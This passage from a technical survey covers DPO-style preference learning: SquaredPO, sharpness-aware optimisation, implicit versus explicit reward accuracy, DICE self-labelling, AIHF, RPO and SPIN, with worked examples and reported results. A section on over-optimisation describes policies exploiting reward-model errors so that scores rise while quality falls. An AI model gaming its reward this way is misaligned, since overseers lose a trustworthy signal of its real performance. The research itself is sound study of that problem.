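This is DPO's score with beta divided by $t$, so the effective beta doubles when a response's probability halves. Pipano and colleagues interpret this as stronger regularisation of responses that have lost probability.

Their condition is necessary but has not been proved sufficient. In the small case with beta at 0.1, for example, SquaredPO's loss is 0.53 for the policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and only 0.30 for the displaced policy (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). DPO's loss is the same for both because they have the same odds of A over B.

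SquaredPO probably helps because it requires much smaller changes in probability. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability, SquaredPO reaches a margin of one when the rejected response falls to 17% of its reference probability, while DPO requires a 22,000-fold fall.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, once with SquaredPO and once with DPO, and GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's summaries. After one epoch (one pass through the data), SquaredPO won 50.8% of comparisons and DPO won 51.8%. After four epochs, SquaredPO won 51.0% and DPO won 34.7%. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but they lost less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

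These results show good protection against overtraining, but neither method improved much on the starting model. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. SquaredPO used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results.

### Changing the optimiser

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) keep the same loss but change how training follows its gradient. They analyse the squeezing effect in the same kind of simple classifier as Ren and Sutherland. Lowering a token's probability makes the model's errors grow, fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply.

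Sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique, counters this. It moves the weights a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In the analysis of a downward push, this reduces the growth of each error by a percentage proportional to the curvature. If the growth falls by 20% where the curvature is 0.4, it falls by 5% where the curvature is 0.1.

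The standard technique nearly doubles the computation in each step. Luo and colleagues therefore move only the output layer's weights, which adds 2–3% to training time. These weights make up 4.64% of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On Reddit summaries, this raised DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 84.2% to 89.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1% to 13.9% for DPO and from 9.0% to 13.3% for CPO. The method is sensitive to $\rho$. On dialogue, one of the four values tested beat plain DPO's 70.5% win rate against the SFT model, and the other three did worse.

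Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 77.0%, whereas Razin and colleagues saw it fall to 54.8% with the same model and benchmark. The severity of displacement evidently depends on the details of training as well as on the pairs. The rate rose to 81.4% with the modified optimiser and to 84.6% with CHES filtering alone, which here removed half of the pairs. Using both raised it to 93.2%. On held-out prompts, using both raised the rate from the original model's 72.3% to 87.7%.

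## How accurately the implicit reward judges responses

DPO trains one network both to write responses and to score them. The reward should rank responses correctly, including responses unlike those in the training pairs. The policy should also tend to write the responses that its reward ranks highly, which an accurate reward doesn't guarantee.

### Three ways to test a trained policy

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 50%. The measure applies to both explicit and implicit rewards. Ranking accuracy leaves out the reference model and is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher likelihood. Win rate measures how often a judge prefers new responses written by the policy to another model's.

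The first two measures can give different results. In the worked pair, which has a 20-token chosen response and a 10-token rejected one, the implicit reward ranks the responses correctly but the likelihood does not.

### Early comparisons with explicit reward models

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad comparison and introduced the RewardBench benchmark. The benchmark's response pairs cover chat, safety, code and mathematics, and many have a checkable reason for preferring one response, such as a bug in the rejected program. Of more than 80 models tested, the best was an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 89.0. Tülu 2, a DPO model with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.1.

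The gap was widest on test sets from older preference datasets. The leading explicit models scored 71–75% there, and the DPO models in the published tables scored 41–56%, which is close to guessing. DPO models did better on trick questions. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.2% on the hard chat section, more than any explicit model in the top 20 except the leader.

These models differed in size, base model and training data, and some of the explicit reward models had been trained on the older datasets. RewardBench's ranking of the models available in 2024 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward type.

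Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed most of these differences. They trained both kinds of reward from the same three base models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on the same preference data. They trained each reward on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. On the training dataset's held-out pairs, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

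The explicit reward also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model writing the responses changed.

### Does judging require learning to write?

One explanation is that DPO trains the network on a harder task. Recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, but DPO can raise a response's implicit reward only by making the policy more likely to write it. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* gives this explanation and adds that DPO's objective needs a larger model to fit well.

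In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this. Their explicit and implicit rewards start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how the reward is computed. The explicit reward comes from a linear head on the final hidden state, and the implicit reward is DPO's log-ratio.

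They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy still almost never writes a correct response. The policy's probability of writing one need not exceed $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ times the reference model's, as with the best policy for a reward of $\delta$ on correct responses and zero on the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in $10^{15}$ attempts, this policy still needs about 45 billion attempts.

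The proof shows only that such a policy exists, so Razin and colleagues also tested whether training produces one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method quickly finds one in every graph. Each prompt described a graph, the chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response listed the same points in an invalid order. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes, even for graphs it had trained on.

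This refutes the claim that a model has to learn to write correct answers before its implicit reward can recognise them. It leaves open the weaker claim about model size, because one artificial task can't show how much capacity DPO needs on ordinary text.

### Why rewording can reverse the ranking

Razin and colleagues found that rewording the responses made the implicit reward fail but not the explicit one. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected ones that disagree. They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and with either reward the models ranked all the training pairs correctly. When the responses were replaced with paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward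 was systematically scoring paraphrases that disagree above those that agree.

To explain this, they work out how one training step changes the reward of a response that is not in the training pair. They hold the hidden states fixed, so that only the linear head or the output vectors learn. For the explicit reward, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar y)=k\,\langle h(\bar y),\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\rangle$$

where $\bar y$ is the other response, $h$ is the hidden state after the whole response, and $k$ is the learning rate times the pair's weight. Suppose the hidden states are (2, 1) for "Yes" and (−1, 1) for "No", and the label prefers "Yes". The difference is (3, 0). If "Sure" is at (1.8, 1.1) and "Nope" at (−0.9, 0.8), their rewards change by +5.4$k$ and −2.7$k$. The explicit reward has learned something about two words it never saw in training, because hidden states tend to encode meaning.

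For the implicit reward, by contrast, the update moves only the logits of "Yes" and "No", as in the earlier case with a frozen hidden state. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" therefore change by the same amount, and their implicit rewards stay equal.

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, assuming fixed hidden states, one-token training responses, a small enough learning rate, and data that both rewards can fit perfectly. The implicit reward's accuracy then stays at exactly 50% on pairs of single tokens that don't appear in the training responses, however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually correctly ranks every pair that the maximum-margin separator for the training data ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how well the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones.

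The theorem predicts 50%, not 2%. The reversal comes from longer responses, where each token of the judged response interacts with each token of the trained one. Let $u$ be a token in the judged response and $v$ a token in the chosen response, with $p$ and $q$ the policy's next-token probabilities at their respective positions. The effect on the judged response's reward is proportional to the inner product of the two hidden states, multiplied by

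$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[u=v]-q(u)-p(v)+\sum_t p(t)\,q(t)$$

where the first term is one if the tokens are identical and zero otherwise.

Suppose that at both positions the policy gives "agree" probability 0.6, "concur" 0.3 and "differ" 0.1. If both tokens are "agree", $\rho$ is 0.26, so training on "agree" raises the reward of other responses that use it. If the judged response has "concur" instead, $\rho$ is −0.44, and its reward falls. This happens because synonyms fit the same place in a sentence, so raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. Training on the rejected response reverses the signs, which raises the reward of responses that use synonyms of rejected words. When comparing unseen words in one-token responses, the effects of the chosen and rejected responses cancel, but in longer responses the contexts differ and the effects need not cancel.

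The experiments trained the whole network, so the mechanism seems to hold even when the hidden states aren't fixed. The near-total reversal is still an extreme case, because the training data contained only eight different responses. Ordinary preference data has thousands, with many ways of wording the same idea.

### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ordinary data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on UltraFeedback. They changed the wording of its test pairs by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and they used mathematics and code to test a change of subject. They trained a second set on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, so RewardBench's mathematics pairs tested a change of wording, while chat and code pairs tested a change of subject. The table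 gives average reward accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward handles new wording better in both halves of the table, as the theory predicts. Razin and colleagues attribute its lead on UltraFeedback's own test set to the same cause, because unseen answers to similar questions are mostly new wordings of familiar content. Lin and colleagues found no lead on familiar data, so the size of the lead probably depends on the training settings.

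The implicit reward's ten-point lead on new subjects is harder to explain, and Razin and colleagues don't settle the cause. Sensitivity to exact tokens may sometimes help, since the correct and incorrect programs in many of RewardBench's code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. The result still shows that implicit rewards are not worse under every kind of shift.

Two other differences between the rewards did not explain the gap. The explicit reward kept its advantage when it also used hidden states from the middle of the response, and removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap. The main conclusions also held for a third kind of reward, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. So the weakness comes from using the likelihood of a response as its score, not from using a language model as a judge.

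### Labelling the model's own responses

The implicit reward costs nothing extra once DPO has finished, so developers can use it to label new data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, do this repeatedly in a method called DICE:

1. Take a model that has already been through DPO and sample 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Score each response by its implicit reward, minus a penalty proportional to its length.
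3. Label the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the original preference data.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current model as the new reference model, and start again.

The length penalty was essential. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set the penalty to make the lengths as equal as possible, which cut the difference to 21 characters.

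Two rounds of DICE raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 18.2% to 27.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two more rounds of DPO on the original data alone lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0%. Asking the model to grade its responses in writing worked better than those extra DPO rounds, but worse than DICE.

In DICE, the implicit reward judges responses that the model has just written to prompts from its own training data, which may explain these gains despite the implicit reward's poor record on unfamiliar text. Chen and colleagues compared its judgments with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of such responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 pairs. Each figure has a standard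 error of about two points, so the lead over the model trained on 555,000 pairs may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar procedure with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. After two rounds, labels from an explicit reward raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 10.1% to 13.9%, while labels from the implicit reward raised it to only 11.1%. Their new prompts came from a different source than the original training data, and they did not report a length penalty or mix in old pairs. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

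DICE is also circular, since its labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference model and $\pi_1$ the policy after the first round of DPO. If a second round maximised $\pi_1$'s implicit reward exactly, with $\pi_1$ as the reference model and the same beta, the formula for the best policy would give

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

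The second round repeats the first round's change, whether or not that change was an improvement. In the small case, a policy that has moved from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) would next move to about (0.68, 0.13, 0.19), as intended. The displaced policy (0.4, 0.05, 0.55) would move to about (0.17, 0.005, 0.82), putting most of its probability on a response that nobody has judged.

In practice, each round also includes the original pairs, whose labels come from outside the model. Chen and colleagues got their best results for Zephyr when these pairs made up half the data, and they warn that a model trained only on its own labels may keep reinforcing its current judgments. They suspect that much of the gain comes from training on responses close to what the model now writes. Improvement stopped after three rounds.

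Researchers can also use the implicit reward to select existing data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compute the margin of every pair with a trained DPO model and keep the 10% with the lowest margins (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*). Models trained on these pairs beat models trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks against the label come first, although they describe the selected pairs as borderline cases that are hard for the model to separate. If the implicit reward misranks more than 10% of the data, which would be normal on unfamiliar pairs, then it misranks every selected pair. The method's success then suggests that the labels were usually right and the reward wrong.

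### Does the policy write what it ranks highly?

Many preference methods aim to make better responses more likely than worse ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that four 7-billion-parameter chat models, including two trained with DPO, gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in only 40–42% of pairs from one dataset. Dividing each response's log-likelihood by its length raised the figure to 53–54%. Perfectly optimising the same objectives would typically have given at least 93% without the division and 73% with it.

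The reference model is largely responsible. Let $c$ be the amount by which the rejected response's log-likelihood exceeds the chosen one's under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's DPO loss falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

or lower. In the worked pair, $c$ is 12. With beta at 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.263, and the policy's current margin gives 0.598. If $c$ were 100, which is quite possible for long responses, the loss would have to reach 0.00005.

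Training normally stops well before that. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from pairs that were already in the right order.

These models can still evaluate and generate responses well despite low ranking accuracy. The raw accuracy partly reflects length, since chosen responses are often longer. A policy will also almost never generate either response word for word. Its output depends on how it chooses each token, which a score for the whole response may not reflect.

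*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two answers about solar panels that both begin "PV cells". The good answer then says that the cells absorb sunlight, and the bad one says that they discharge mystical energy. An implicit reward adds up contributions from every token, so it can separate the two answers by a wide margin that comes mostly from later words. The policy may still be nearly as likely to start the bad answer as the good one, and it is hard to recover from a bad start.

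To find out which part of a response determines its quality, Xiao and colleagues cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete the fragments, and scored the results with an explicit reward model. A difference in quality appeared within the first few tokens and grew more slowly as the fragments got longer. They propose cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training, which puts more weight on the beginnings of responses. When they checked the shortened pairs with the same reward model, the preference label still held in 91–98% of them.

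With DPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral base model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama base model. Equal lengths also stop the policy from learning that longer is better, and the DPO models' answers did get shorter. But this can't fully explain the gains, because SimPO's win rates also rose while its answers got longer. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate rose but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, so the benefit is less clear for stronger starting models.

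### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In the two-stage method, a policy can learn to exploit errors in its reward model, so that its score rises while its responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting one fixed reward model play the part of human judges. It labelled the data for a second reward model, and they tracked the first model's score as they optimised against the second. For reinforcement learning, the relationship has the form

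$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back to its starting level at about 55.

Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but the same pattern appears. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, each with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose and then fell. In runs that moved far from the reference model, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined.

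The formula above fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than evidence for any particular equation. IPO deteriorated least, which is consistent with its finite target margin. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better.

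Small models' implicit rewards also tracked response length more closely. A length penalty improved length-adjusted results but did not prevent the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the same freedom that permits likelihood displacement. The loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data, such as C in the small case. A separate reward model can also misjudge C, but the error does harm only if reinforcement learning then samples C. In a direct method, a higher implicit reward for C already means the policy writes C more often. When the team trained a small network on one preference between two sequences, all three losses moved probability to sequences outside the data.

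Some loss of probability on the chosen responses is unavoidable, however. If SFT has made the reference model match the distribution of chosen responses, their average log-ratio equals

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes at all. In the summarisation runs, win rates first improved as this average fell and got worse only later. Moderate likelihood displacement is therefore compatible with progress.

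Reward accuracy is of little use for predicting when the win rate will start to fall. Among models of the same size, neither reward accuracy nor the loss had a discernible relationship with win rate. Ranking accuracy is only somewhat more useful. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that it rose with the win rate while the policy was close to the reference model, but later kept rising as the win rate fell. The test loss was also still improving as the win rate fell, so deciding when to stop training requires sampling responses and judging them.

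## Learning an explicit reward and a policy in one problem

DPO doesn't use an explicit reward model, although explicit rewards generalize better to new wording. The two-stage method uses one but fits it only to preference pairs, not to the demonstrations (the example answers used in SFT), which also contain information about what people want. Li and colleagues proposed Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which fits an explicit reward to both kinds of data and requires the policy to be the best one for that reward.

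### A problem with two levels

AIHF chooses the reward's parameters $\phi$ by solving

$$\max_\phi\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The constraint requires the policy $\pi_\phi$ to maximise the KL-penalised objective of the two-stage method, so the reward alone determines the policy. The first term of the upper problem is high when the policy assigns high probability to the demonstrations. The second is high when the reward ranks the responses in each preference pair as the judges did. The weight $w$ sets how much the demonstrations count.

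Only the demonstration term involves the policy. When $w$ is zero, the problem reduces to the two-stage method, in which developers fit the reward to the pairs without using the policy's outputs and then train the policy on the finished reward.

With demonstrations, the two levels can no longer be solved separately, because the probability of a demonstration under the best policy depends on the normalising constant $Z(x)$, and so on the reward of every possible response. A demonstration is likely only if its reward is high compared with those of the other responses the policy could generate, so fitting the reward requires samples from the policy. By contrast, a preference pair involves just two responses. Zeng and colleagues point out that when only two responses exist and the reference model gives them equal probability, each is as likely to be chosen as a demonstration as to be preferred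 in a comparison.

### The reward gradient and the algorithm

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. AIHF's demonstration term is a problem of this kind, and its gradient for one demonstration $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\Big)$$

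Training raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of each of the policy's responses in proportion to how often the policy generates it.

In the small example, rewards of (1, 0, 0) with beta = 1 give a best policy of about (0.73, 0.16, 0.11). The table shows how a single piece of data pushes each reward.

| Data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of A | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
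| Demonstration of C | −0.73 | −0.16 | +0.89 |
| "A preferred to B" | +0.27 | −0.27 | 0 |

Either demonstration changes C's reward, but the preference label does not, so demonstrations provide information about responses that appear in no pair. If the reward can take any values, the changes from demonstrations cancel out once the policy produces each response as often as the demonstrators did.

The algorithm alternates between the policy and the reward:

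1. Hold the reward fixed and improve the policy against it with reinforcement learning, for example PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration, and sample a response from the improved policy.
3. Draw a preference pair.
4. Update the reward. Raise it for the demonstration and lower it for the policy's response, and raise the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's, with the usual larger weight for misranked pairs.
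5. Return to the first step.

Computing the exact gradient requires samples from the best policy for the current reward. Finding that policy before every update would be far too slow, so the algorithm samples from its current policy instead.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm still approaches a stationary point despite this shortcut. The gradient of the upper objective is zero there, but the point need not be the best reward. Over $K$ rounds, with reward updates scaled by $1/\sqrt K$, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, as does the average squared gradient. Running a hundred times as many rounds makes the bound on each ten times smaller.

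The proof assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes that the process can get from any state to any other and that the influence of its starting state fades quickly. If each token counts as a step, text generation violates this assumption, because a text only gets longer. The proof requires exact policy updates, and its bound contains the square root of the number of state-action combinations. For ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that factor is about $10^{23}$. The theorem supports the idea of alternating, but its bound is too large to give a useful estimate of how many rounds a language model needs.

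### Does the constraint add anything?

If the reward model can express every reward, inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations alone leads to the same policy as SFT. Zeng and colleagues expect inverse reinforcement learning to generalise better because its policy has to be optimal for some reward. But any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so with such a reward model the constraint rules out nothing.

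The constraint matters when the reward model is limited. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, give an example with three equally likely responses and one demonstration. SFT pushes the demonstrated response's probability to one. If the reward must lie between zero and $R$, with $R$ and beta both at 1, the best fit gives the demonstrated response a probability of 0.58 and each of the others 0.21. (The formula printed in the paper doubles the probabilities of the other two, which would make the total exceed one.) The difference from SFT comes from the bound on the reward, and with $R$ at 10 the demonstrated response gets 0.9999.

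Some of a neural reward model's own limits may be useful because they make a reward learned from one answer generalize to rewordings of it. This generalization seems a better reason to expect a benefit than the optimality constraint.

Zeng and colleagues also cite the older theory of imitation, in which one mistake takes the learner into unfamiliar situations and the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. They cite a newer analysis in which the error doesn't grow this way if training minimises the SFT loss exactly. Exact minimisation isn't achievable for neural networks, so the theory leaves open whether SFT needs replacing.

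### DPO with an SFT term, from pessimism

Putting DPO's implicit reward into AIHF's upper problem removes the lower one:

$$\max_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is DPO plus SFT on the demonstrations, which Li and colleagues call Direct AIHF. It needs one trained network and no sampling.

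*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) arrives at the same kind of loss, under the name RPO (regularized preference optimization), by a different route. The concern there is that many rewards fit the pairs equally well and some of them wrongly favour responses that nobody has judged. A pessimistic policy should do well under the least favourable reward that still fits the data:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)$$

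Here $\nu$ is a fixed source of baseline responses, such as the chosen ones, and $\eta$ sets how strictly the reward must fit the pairs. The baseline is necessary because adding a constant to every reward does not change how well the reward fits the labels.

Suppose the maximum and minimum can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The formula for the reward then turns the first three terms into

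$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}r(x,y)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is beta times the SFT loss on the baseline responses. The remaining term becomes DPO's loss when the implicit reward replaces $r$. Adding the SFT loss to DPO's loss is therefore a way of making a worst-case assumption about the reward.

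This small example shows the effect of pessimism. All three rewards below fit the preference for A over B equally well, since each scores A one point higher than B. Beta is 1 and the baseline response is A.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Best policy | Pessimism term |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.43, 0.10, 0.47 | +0.14 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | −0.38 |
| 1, 0, −2 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.02 | −0.48 |

Minimising the term favours a low reward for C, which keeps probability from moving to C. AIHF is pessimistic in the same way, because its reward update lowers the reward of the policy's current responses relative to the demonstrations.

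*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* proves a guarantee for finite datasets that cover only part of the response space, and reports consistent improvements over DPO. However, how well pessimism works depends on the quality of its baseline. If C is the best answer, the SFT term suppresses it, which may be why that term made some models worse in tests by Im and colleagues.

### Learning from the policy's own samples

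*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which uses demonstrations without preference labels. SPIN treats each demonstration as chosen and the current policy's answer to the same prompt as rejected. It then trains on these pairs with DPO's loss, using the current policy as the reference model. After each round, the new policy generates new rejected answers.

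The labels assume that a demonstration is always better than the model's answer. This is reasonable for a weak model, but SPIN cannot detect when the model's answers have become better than the demonstrations.

SPIN is also closer to SFT than it looks. At the start of a round, the policy is the same one that wrote the rejected answers. The average gradient of their log-likelihoods is

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

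so the rejected answers cancel out on average, and the first update points in the same direction as SFT. The methods diverge only as the policy moves away from the samples.

This may explain why fresher samples improved scores so little in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. Its IRFT method generalises SPIN by letting developers choose how often to generate new answers. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr SFT model started with an average score of 59.48 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics. Two rounds of SPIN raised the average to 61.02. IRFT did best with ten generations, which raised it to 61.03, while sixteen generations raised it only to 60.25.

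SPIN's developers found that its first round was comparable to DPO trained on 62,000 new preference pairs, and that its second round was better than DPO on most of the tests. Adding SPIN's loss to DPO's loss on real pairs gives Self-Play AIHF. Zeng and colleagues equate this combination with SPAC, the method in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (2024), but they also list SPAC among the methods that use only preference data.

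### Adding rewards or pooling evidence

Li and colleagues argue that joint fitting uses data more sensibly than separate stages when one dataset is much larger than the other. For example, suppose there are two possible responses, and 80 of 100 demonstrations give response 1 and 20 give response 2, but response 2 wins nine of ten comparisons.

In the two-stage method, SFT matches the demonstrations, so the reference model's odds for response 1 are 4:1. The reward fitted to the comparisons implies odds of 1:9. With beta at 1, the best policy's odds are the product of the two, which is the same as adding the rewards. The product is 4:9, so response 1 has a probability of 0.31.

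The joint method counts each demonstration and each comparison as one observation. Response 1 is favored in 81 of the 110 observations, so its probability is 0.74. The ten comparisons barely change the result from the hundred demonstrations. The next table adds other cases, including two from Li and colleagues in which the responses are equally good but the smaller dataset is misleading by chance.

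| Demonstrations, 1 to 2 | Comparisons, 1 to 2 | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 1 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 800 to 200 | 1 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 80 to 20 | 9 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 50 to 50 | 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 6 to 4 | 50 to 50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The joint answer is clearly better in the last two rows. Li and colleagues prove that it has lower variance than an estimate from either dataset alone, if both datasets reflect the same underlying reward.

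That assumption often fails, because writing an answer and judging one are different tasks. Response 1 might be a common misconception that most people write down but reject when they see the correct answer beside it. The two-stage method then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.69, while the joint method gives it 0.26. Collecting more demonstrations of the same quality makes the joint method's result worse. Counting observations equally ignores that a small set of careful comparisons can be worth more than a large set of hurried demonstrations. Developers could lower the weight $w$, but they would need to know which dataset to trust.

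The third row shows another drawback of the joint method. When demonstrations and comparisons favor the same response, the two-stage method favors it more strongly than either source does alone, while the joint method falls between them. Pooling the two sources is right for estimating how often people choose each response, but it is less suitable if the policy should write the better response nearly every time.

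The comparison also fixes beta at 1, although developers of two-stage systems can raise it when they have few preference pairs. In the first row, a beta of about 6 would give response 1 the same 0.74 as joint fitting. Joint fitting adds a default that adjusts to the amount of data.

A simulation by Li and colleagues illustrates a different weakness of separate stages. They drew 2,000 demonstrations covering 45 of 50 responses, and 200 comparisons for every pair among all 50. SFT gave the five missing responses a probability of zero. The two-stage policy multiplies these reference probabilities, so it could never recover the missing responses, whereas the joint policy could. But the joint method had ample evidence about them, because 200 comparisons for each of the 1,225 pairs gave it 245,000 in total. A real language model also never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the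 failure would be less absolute.

### Experiments with small models

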